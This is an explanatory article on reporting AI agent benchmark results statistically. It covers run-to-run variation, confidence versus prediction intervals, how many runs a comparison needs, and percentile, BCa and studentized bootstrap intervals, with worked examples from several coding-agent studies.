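# Showing AI agent evaluation results as distributions with bootstrap confidence intervals

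## Tasks, runs and averages: what an agent evaluation produces

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model tools, feeds back the results and decides when the work continues. To measure how well an agent works, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, each with defined inputs and its own scoring rule. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, each task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the agent succeeds if its repair passes automated tests. A run is one independent attempt by an agent at a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and treats every score as a measure of the model and scaffold together.

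The same agent often gets different results on the same task. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, and the tools and servers around it add more variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of their text, after which small differences grow into different solutions. The runs still differed when the model's sampling temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Yet most researchers run an agent once per task and report the fraction of tasks it solved, which is a point estimate, a single number used to estimate the agent's performance.

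### The table behind the average

Repeating the evaluation produces a table. Each row is a task, each column is a benchmark run (one attempt at every task), and each cell holds the result of one run. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, used a notation for programs that learn video games by trial and error, and it carries over to agents. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the mean over the whole table is

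$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{m,n}.$$

Here is a small invented case with five tasks and four runs, where 1 is a pass and 0 a failure.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Task 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Task 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Task 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Task 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
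| Benchmark run | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% | mean 55% |

The agent passed 11 of 20 runs, or 55%. A developer who had run the benchmark once would have reported 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on luck. A single benchmark run could not have produced 55%, because a score on five pass/fail tasks is always a multiple of 20%.

All of the variation comes from tasks 3 and 4. Real evaluations can look much like this. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, covers 32 combinations of scenario and persona. In five repetitions with the same model, 15 combinations passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results.

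The columns are less reliable than the rows. If the runs are independent, their order within a row is arbitrary, so someone has to choose how to line them up. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, the first column holds the run of each task that finished first, the second holds the run that finished second, and so on. The top agent's three columns came to 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. If task 4's only pass in the small table had come in run 2 instead of run 1, the four benchmark runs would score 60%, 60%, 60% and 40%. The mean and every task's pass rate would stay the same, but the agent would look much steadier. Columns are informative only when the runs in them shared something, such as a day when the model's server behaved oddly.

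### Three meanings of one error bar

Charts of benchmark results often show an error bar, a thin line through the top of each bar. Readers may take it for the spread of individual runs, the uncertainty of the mean, or the range in which the next run should fall. These are different quantities, and more data affects them differently.

The spread of individual results is the outcome distribution. Percentiles describe it, and so does the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their mean:

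$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

For the four benchmark runs in the example, the standard deviation $s$ is 19 percentage points. Four runs are a weak basis for this estimate, since moving task 4's pass to run 2 would reduce it to 10 points. More runs make the estimate more reliable, but the standard deviation has no systematic tendency to change with the number of observations, as Cumming, Fidler and Vaux explain in *Error bars in experimental biology*.

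The uncertainty of the mean concerns a different distribution. Imagine repeating the entire evaluation many times, with four fresh runs of every task, and writing down the mean each time. Those means would scatter around the agent's true mean, the value it would reach with unlimited runs. Their scatter is the sampling distribution, and the standard error estimates its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

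In the example, the standard error is 19 divided by 2, or a little under 10 points. It shrinks slowly with more runs, since halving it takes four times as many.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A method for building 95% confidence intervals is designed to produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. The 95% describes the method, since any one interval either contains the true value or misses it. Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval actually contains the true value, and it can fall below 95% when there are few runs. The bootstrap builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results. Each draw creates a new data set of the same size, with replacement, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all, and the mean is then recomputed. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of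 the recomputed means can serve as the interval.

Error bars that extend one standard error each way give much less confidence than a 95% interval. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, they are a 68% confidence interval when the sample is large and only a 58% interval when it has three observations. The textbook 95% interval for the mean is $\bar{x} \pm t \cdot \mathrm{SE}$, where $t$ is about 1.96 for large samples and 3.18 for four observations. The multiplier is larger for small samples because the standard deviation is estimated from less data. For the four benchmark runs, the formula gives an interval of roughly 25% to 85%.

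The range for the next run is a prediction interval. A 95% prediction interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain one new result 95% of the time. It has to allow for the uncertainty of the mean and for the new run's own randomness, so for roughly bell-shaped data the formula is

$$\bar{x} \pm t \cdot s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}.$$

For the example, this runs from −13% to 123%, which includes impossible pass rates. Four scores are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution, and the distribution here is not bell-shaped anyway. Counting the possible outcomes works better. If the observed pass rates of tasks 3 and 4 were the true ones, the next benchmark run would score 40% with probability 3/8, 60% with probability 1/2 and 80% with probability 1/8. Even this understates the spread, because it assumes that tasks 1 and 2 can never fail and task 5 can never pass.

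In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each result by the probability that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. One agent, the scaffold pi with the model GLM-5.3 Flash, did the task 52 times under the same settings. Its mean score was 0.7361, with a standard deviation of 0.0104 and a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.7332 to 0.7389. The score of the next run would usually fall outside that interval. By the formula above, the 95% prediction interval for a single run is about 0.715 to 0.757, more than seven times as wide.

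If the standard deviation stayed at 0.0104, the same formulas would give these half-widths for other numbers of runs:

| Runs | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval of the mean | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0104 | ±0.0165 | ±0.0370 |
| 13 | 0.0104 | ±0.0063 | ±0.0235 |
| 52 | 0.0104 | ±0.0029 | ±0.0211 |
| 208 | 0.0104 | ±0.0014 | ±0.0206 |

As the number of runs grows, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero. The prediction interval also narrows at first, as the estimates of the mean and standard deviation improve, but it levels off at about two standard deviations on each side of the mean because more past runs don't make the next one less random.

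Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, call the precision of an estimate "inferential uncertainty" and the spread of individual results "outcome variability", and found that even experts confuse the two. It is easy to label which one a chart shows. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, has only three runs and calls its standard deviations descriptive estimates of run-to-run variability rather than confidence intervals.

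### Uncertainty about which tasks

Everything above treats the tasks as fixed. Readers often want to know how an agent would do on tasks of this kind in general, which makes the choice of tasks a second source of uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish these two goals. More independent runs can make the uncertainty about the mean on the benchmark's own tasks as small as anyone likes. But even if researchers knew the agent's exact pass rate on every benchmark task, they would still be uncertain about its mean over a wider population of tasks, because the unseen tasks might be easier or harder.

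A confidence interval can be much wider when the tasks are treated as a sample than when they are fixed. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering design tasks and ran one of them, the model Sonnet 5.5 in the scaffold Claude Code, three times on each task. This agent's mean score was 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% bootstrap interval was 0.305 to 0.326 with the tasks fixed, and 0.230 to 0.400 with both runs and tasks treated as samples. Extra runs do little to narrow the wider interval. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) estimated that repetition could narrow this kind of interval by at most 23% on a set of 99 programming problems.

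Momeni and colleagues also warn that neither of their intervals predicts a new complete run. In their own data, for example, the second of the three runs averaged 0.303 over all 26 tasks, which is outside the narrower interval even though that interval was calculated partly from that run.

The same table also yields several standard deviations. Momeni and colleagues report 0.011 between the means of complete runs, 0.039 on average between runs of the same task, and 0.225 between the means of different tasks. In the five-task example, the corresponding figures are 19, 22 and 45 percentage points. Readers cannot tell from a "±" alone which standard deviation it refers to, and in PhysDesignBench the largest is about twenty times the smallest.

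### What a cell can hold

The right way to draw the table depends on what its cells contain. For pass/fail results, a task's pass rate $p$ fully describes its outcome distribution, so the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, adds no information. The important details are how pass rates vary across tasks and how many runs were used to estimate each one.

Some scoring rules give graded levels. In PhysDesignBench, a submitted design can be invalid, valid but short of its performance targets, or good enough to pass. These levels have an order but no natural distances between them, so coding them as 0, 1 and 2 and averaging them means assuming that the two steps are equal.

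Other rules give a score on a continuous scale. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of experts' annotations about fruit-fly genes that an agent recovers, gives partial credit for near misses, and counts a failed run as zero. Such a rule can produce a cluster of zeros alongside a spread of other scores. On one PhysDesignBench task, the three runs scored 0.340, 0.117 and 0.000. Their mean, 0.152, does not show that one design received zero because it was not eligible for a score.

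Cost and running time cannot fall below zero, but a few long runs can produce values far above the rest. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka saw one agent spend $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 on three identical jobs. Time limits also distort the results, because runs that would have lasted longer all stop at or near the limit.

Finally, some quantities are defined only for a set of runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. In the example, four of the five tasks have at least one pass in four runs and two have four passes, so pass@4 is estimated at 80% and pass^4 at 40%. The best score among k runs and the time horizon also require a set of runs. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, such as 50%. None of these quantities has a value for a single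 run, so a chart cannot show them as one dot per run. It can show the estimate and its uncertainty, with any individual runs in a separate panel.

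## How far a single average can mislead when runs are few

Cost is the usual reason for running an agent only once per task. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) did so because repeating an evaluation for dozens of models would be too expensive. The version 1.0 results of *Accelerate Bench* also contain one run for each of 384 combinations of agent and task. Such results can mislead more when an agent's performance varies more from run to run.

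### Why identical settings give different results

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature raises the chance of picking an unlikely token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable one.

Runs at temperature 0 still differ because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 only postpones the first difference. With the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position at which two runs diverged was the 5th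 token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0.

After that token the model is continuing a different text, so its later probabilities differ too. In one of their examples, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to "search for" the relevant code in the first run and to "check" the source code in the second, and this small difference led to different first commands. In the first run it searched one file, whose location it had assumed, and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second it searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

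The agent's surroundings also vary. Commands take different amounts of time, downloads fail, and a company that hosts a model can change its software or reroute requests without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their scaffold versions and model names, but count any changes at the hosting company as part of the variation they measured, since customers cannot prevent them.

A language model judge adds its own variation to the scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, had its judge score the same recorded runs three times. The success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for two models. Repeating the whole test three times, with new runs each time, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Three repetitions are too few to work out how much of this variation comes from the judge, but its share does not look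 negligible. Mechanical scoring can be much steadier. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained and rescored some of the programs their agents had delivered, the scores changed by about 0.0002 at most, while scores from different runs of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01.

### Machine resources and time limits

Coding agents install packages, compile programs and run tests, so memory, processor speed and network speed can decide whether they finish in time. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous machine settings. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that pass rates on the same benchmark rose by about 5 to 10 points when memory limits and the agents' time limits were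 removed. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks, such as training a text classifier, that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that agents solved reliably without them.

A resource limit that applies equally to every run shifts all the scores together, so repeating the evaluation does not reveal its effect. Resources that fluctuate add to run-to-run variation. For example, tasks that share a machine also share its network connection, and slow downloads leave less time for the work itself. A task near the time limit can then pass in one run and time out in the next. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large swings in single-run scores from infrastructure problems and therefore averages four runs of each benchmark. Averaging four independent runs halves the random part of the error but does not correct for a time limit that is too short in all four.

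Researchers also have to decide which runs to count. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors such as crashed environments or interrupted model services. It kept the runs that reached the time limit and scored whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of those passed. Excluding the timeouts, or counting them all as failures, would have changed the pass rate. A chart should therefore include the number of excluded runs and the reasons for excluding them.

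For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also require new runs whenever the resources change, because scores under different limits are not comparable.

### Ten runs of 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these studies of run-to-run variation. They tested three models with each of two scaffolds, both at temperature 0 and at the developers' recommended temperature. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives each configuration's mean pass rate ± standard deviation across its ten benchmark runs.

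| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

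Within a configuration, the best and worst benchmark runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. This range tends to widen with more runs, because each run is another chance of an extreme result. For bell-shaped scores, ten runs span about three standard deviations on average. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which means two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement from 31% to 33%, based on one run of each agent, could easily be luck.

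Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six rows and the same in the other two, though ten runs are too few to establish that temperature 0 increases the variation. Temperature 0 did change what the researchers were measuring, since DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower with one scaffold and 15 points lower with the other.

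Some differences in the table are far too large to be noise. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym, and any single run of each would have shown the difference.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

A team that wants an agent for its own project may have only one task, so it can't average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this situation with a flight-delay task. In their main experiment, they combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. In each run, the agent received a working program and could test up to 40 changes. The researchers then scored the final program on a million flights the agent had never seen, using a ranking score called AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the original program scored 0.7148.

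Excluding ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.0107. The six agents' means ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Two runs of the same agent therefore often differed by more than the gap between the highest and lowest means.

The researchers then calculated how often a comparison based on three runs per agent would mislead. For each pair of agents with the same model, they compared every possible draw of three runs from one with every possible draw of three from the other. The agent with the lower overall mean had the higher three-run average in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, whereas a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

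The upper end of that range is less serious than it sounds. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the means for pi and Hermes were only 0.0015 apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.0023. Even 52 runs of each don't settle which is better, and a team that picked the wrong one would lose very little. But single runs can also mislead when the difference is well established. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the mean score by 0.0091, with a 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115, yet a comparison of one run of each would still favour the smaller model 28% of the time.

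These results come from one task, and the size of the variation depends on the data. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the typical standard deviation within an agent fell to 0.0060 and the spread between the agents' means fell to 0.0021, so the variation within an agent still exceeded the differences between agents.

### How many runs a comparison needs

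A short calculation gives the number of runs. Suppose two agents have the same run-to-run standard deviation, $\mathrm{sd}$, and their true means differ by $\mathrm{gap}$. Each agent does $n$ runs. The mean of $n$ independent runs has variance $\mathrm{sd}^2/n$, and the variances of two independent means add, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \mathrm{sd}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

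In a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers conclude that the agents differ if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, they would reach that conclusion only about half the time, because the observed gap falls below the true one as often as above it. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

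$$\mathrm{gap} = 2.80\,\mathrm{sd}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2\,\mathrm{sd}^2}{\mathrm{gap}^2} \approx \frac{16\,\mathrm{sd}^2}{\mathrm{gap}^2}.$$

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. These are the counts that the two studies give:

| Comparison | Standard deviation | Gap | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 points | 5 points | 2 |
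| SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 points | 2 points | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 points | 1 point | 36 |
| Flight task, GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0104 | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Flight task, two scaffolds with GLM-5.3 | 0.0104 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Flight task, two scaffolds with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0104 | 0.0039 | 113 |

The gaps in the last two rows are the largest that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observed with each model. Picking the largest gap after seeing the data tends to exaggerate the true difference, which makes the required number of runs look too small. They recommend planning around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

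The standard deviation is also uncertain. If it is estimated from five trial runs of an agent with bell-shaped scores, its 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Since the formula squares the standard deviation, the right number of runs could be from about a third to eight times the calculated number. The formula also gives too few runs when $n$ is very small. With two runs of each agent, the multiplier for the test is 4.30 instead of 1.96 if the standard deviation has to be estimated from those runs, so the 2 in the first row holds only if the researchers already know the standard deviation from earlier work.

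Small samples can also make identical agents look different. A blog post by the Flowers Team compares two sets of five runs on a simulated running task. The difference was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.031), but both sets came from the same algorithm. A test at the 5% level should produce such false positives in 5% of comparisons between identical agents, and more often if its assumptions fail.

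Leaderboards make the problem worse because the top place depends partly on luck. If twelve equally good agents each ran the benchmark once, the winner would score on average 1.6 standard deviations above its true mean. The leading scores are also often very close. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in web applications, and the top three scored 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2%. Even if the standard deviation between benchmark runs were only one percentage point, distinguishing the first agent from the third would take 33 runs of each agent.

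### Medians and the Atari 100k benchmark

The formula above is for means, and other summaries can need many more runs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, found this several years before anyone raised the issue for language-model agents. Their Atari 100k benchmark gives an algorithm the equivalent of two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 video games. Published results mostly came from three or five runs. Because one very high score can dominate a mean, researchers usually averaged the runs of each game and then reported the median of those averages.

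Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the results to see what someone with a smaller budget might have reported. The medians varied so much between sets that the published ranking of two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, may well have been in the wrong order.

The medians were also biased, meaning that even on average they differed from the true value. The five-task example has the same problem. If the true pass rates are the observed ones (100%, 100%, 50%, 25% and 0%), the true median is 50%. After a single benchmark run, however, each task scores 0 or 1, and the median is 1 whenever task 3 or task 4 passes, which happens with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The median after one run therefore averages 62.5%. With four runs per task, it averages about 54%. The mean is unbiased and averages 55% for any number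 of runs.

In the Atari results, the expected median score of one algorithm, SPR, shifted by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Its advantage over a competing algorithm was only 0.08. This bias differed in size and direction between algorithms, so it did not cancel out in comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that reliable comparisons of medians would take 50 to 100 runs, although many researchers had assumed that 20 or 30 were plenty. They recommended the interquartile mean instead, which averages the middle half of all individual scores. It is less sensitive to extreme results than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median.

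The figure of 50 to 100 doesn't transfer directly to language-model agents. Each Atari run trained a new player from scratch, while runs of a language-model agent all start from the same trained model.

### Why averages over many tasks are steadier

If the runs of different tasks are independent, their lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. Let $p_m$ be the agent's true pass rate on task $m$. One attempt at that task has variance $p_m(1-p_m)$, so the standard deviation of the score from one attempt at all $M$ tasks is

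$$\mathrm{sd} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{M}},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the mean pass rate. For the five-task example, with the observed pass rates, the left-hand formula gives 13 points. (The four actual benchmark runs happened to scatter more, at 19.) The bound on the right requires only the mean, and it is highest when the mean is 50%. It is then 22 points for 5 tasks, 9 for 32, 5 for 100 and 2.2 for 500.

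The real figure is lower than the bound when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, because those tasks add no variation. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the bound is 2.2 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.1.

An average score can vary little between runs. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 68 data analysis tasks, each a sequence of about 33 questions, and scored each task by the share of correct answers. They ran the whole benchmark three times with each of two models. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.81 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.95 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The overall score is averaged first over the questions in each task and then over the tasks.

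Three runs can miss a lot of variation, and scores on smaller parts of the benchmark varied more than the overall score. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the standard deviation was 5.4 points on the three sports tasks and 4.6 on the 19 geoscience tasks. The main results table gives this model 16.6% in geoscience, while the mean of its three repeated runs was 22.3%. Even if the overall score is reliable to within a point or two, readers can't assume the same precision for each subject.

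Run-to-run variation contributed less to the uncertainty than the choice of tasks did. When Xu and colleagues treated the 68 tasks as a sample of possible tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 was 36.1% to 50.9%, about 7 points either side of its score.

### When one run per task is enough

One run of each agent is enough to compare them on a fixed set of tasks if the smallest gap that matters is at least four times the standard deviation between benchmark runs. This follows from setting $n = 1$ in the formula for the number of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, where the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the smallest gap that matters would have to be at least 6 points.

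The standard deviation cannot be estimated from a single run, but for pass/fail tasks the bound above can be used instead. An agent that scores 60% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points, so a gap of 9 points between two such agents would be safe to treat as a real difference. The bound assumes that the tasks are independent. If the model's server slows down for an afternoon and dozens of tasks time out together, their errors do not cancel out, and the bound can be too low.

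One run per task can also be the better use of a budget when the aim is to estimate performance on a wider population of tasks. Zhou calculated how much repetition can help. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true pass rates between tasks, and $\mu_w$ the average variance between runs of the same task. With one run per task, the variance of the overall mean is $(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)/M$. Unlimited repetition would reduce it to $\sigma_b^2/M$, so repetition can shrink the variance by at most a factor of

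$$1 + \frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

Across 16 models on 99 programming problems, the median value of this factor was 1.34. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so for the median model even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%. Adding a third more tasks, with one run of each, would narrow it by about the same amount.

New tasks cost money too, since someone has to write and check them. If a new task costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$, Zhou's formula for the most economical number of runs per task is

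$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}.$$

With the median factor of 1.34, and a task that costs ten times as much as a run, the optimum is about two runs. Precision changes little around that number. Zhou's main reason for doing two or three runs is to estimate $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_b^2$ separately, which is impossible with a single run. These measurements come from models that wrote programs without using tools, at a single temperature. Repeated runs would be more useful for agents whose results vary more from run to run.

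A single run is never enough to describe how an agent performs on an individual task. In the first benchmark run of the five-task example, the agent passed tasks 1 to 4. Later runs showed that it passes task 3 only about half the time, and it never passed task 4 again.

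## How the bootstrap makes an interval, and where it fails with few runs

The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates a sampling distribution without repeating the whole evaluation. It draws new samples from the observed results, which stand in for all the results the agent could produce.

### Resampling five scores

Suppose an agent scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90 in five runs of one task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.35. The simplest bootstrap interval for it takes four steps:

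1. Draw five scores at random from the observed five, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Compute the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps about 10,000 times.
4. Sort the means and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Three resamples might look like this:

| Drawn scores | Mean |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.10, 0.25, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.21 |
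| 0.90, 0.30, 0.90, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.49 |

Five scores allow only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ordered resamples, all equally likely, so a computer can list every one and find the exact 95% percentile interval, which is 0.16 to 0.64. The interval depends heavily on the one high score, 0.90. About a third of the resamples miss it and have means of 0.30 or less, while any resample that contains it twice has a mean of at least 0.42.

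The same steps work for any other summary statistic if step 2 computes that statistic instead of the mean. For the median of these scores, the interval is 0.10 to 0.90, the whole range of the data.

Larger samples have too many possible resamples to list, so the bootstrap draws them at random, which adds a little noise. Two researchers with the same data will therefore get slightly different intervals, as *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) notes. It gives 1,000 resamples as the minimum, and Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 for their summary scores. With 10,000 random resamples of the five scores, the upper end of the interval will usually be 0.63 or 0.64.

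### BCa and studentized intervals

The percentile interval works best when the resampled means are spread symmetrically around the original estimate. Two refinements deal with skewed data.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same resamples but reads off different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The bias correction $z_0$ comes from the share of resampled means that fall below the original estimate, converted to a position on the normal curve. It is zero when the share is exactly half. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness, and for a mean it is

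$$a = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^3}{6\left[\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right]^{3/2}}.$$

If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the two percentiles to read off are

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+1.96}{1-a(z_0+1.96)}\right).$$

When $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, BCa uses the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For the five scores, $z_0$ is almost zero and $a$ is 0.096, so BCa uses the 5.0th and 99.2nd percentiles and gives an interval of 0.18 to 0.66. The upper end is sensitive to how ties are counted. About 5% of the resampled means exactly equal 0.35, and counting half of those as below 0.35 would raise the upper end to 0.76.

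The studentized bootstrap also computes a standard error for each resample. It then records how many of these standard errors separate the resampled mean from the original one:

$$t^* = \frac{\bar{x}^*-\bar{x}}{\mathrm{SE}^*}.$$

The percentiles of $t^*$, here −6.53 and 1.81, replace the ±1.96 of the normal formula. The lower percentile is so far from zero because a resample without the 0.90 has both a low mean and a very small standard error. The original sample could likewise have missed a high value, so the method extends the interval upwards by 6.53 standard errors and downwards by 1.81.

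| Method | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| Normal formula, $\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ | 0.07 to 0.63 |
| $t$ formula, $\bar{x} \pm 2.78\,\mathrm{SE}$ | −0.04 to 0.74 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Studentized bootstrap | 0.09 to 1.27 |

The studentized interval accounts for the skewness most fully, but it extends well beyond the highest possible score. Five results are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution, so a method that relies on that shape can produce a badly wrong interval.

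BCa is more useful in larger samples. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared it with the percentile method at nine sample sizes on eleven measures of image analysis, and BCa had higher coverage in all 99 comparisons. For pass rates, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that BCa reliably reached 95% coverage when there were more than 50 results and the true rate was below 90%. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that the percentile method did better with only a few runs of game-playing programs.

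### Is the bootstrap necessary?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that the bootstrap is usually unnecessary for an ordinary average. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent results is approximately normally distributed even if the individual results are not, as long as their variance is finite. The formula $\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ then gives a valid interval without any simulation. Miller would keep the bootstrap for complicated sampling schemes and summaries.

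For means the argument is strong, because the bootstrap only approximates a number that a formula gives exactly. With unlimited resamples, the standard deviation of the resampled means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is the usual standard error multiplied by a factor slightly below 1. For the five scores it is 0.126, compared with a standard error of 0.141. For 500 results the factor is 0.999, and the two methods agree for all practical purposes.

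The normal formula always gives an interval that extends equally far above and below the estimate, which is wrong for a skewed sample of moderate size. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives an example in which an interval with the right coverage had to extend 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it. The percentile interval at least extends farther on the correct side. For the five scores, it extends 0.19 below the mean and 0.29 above.

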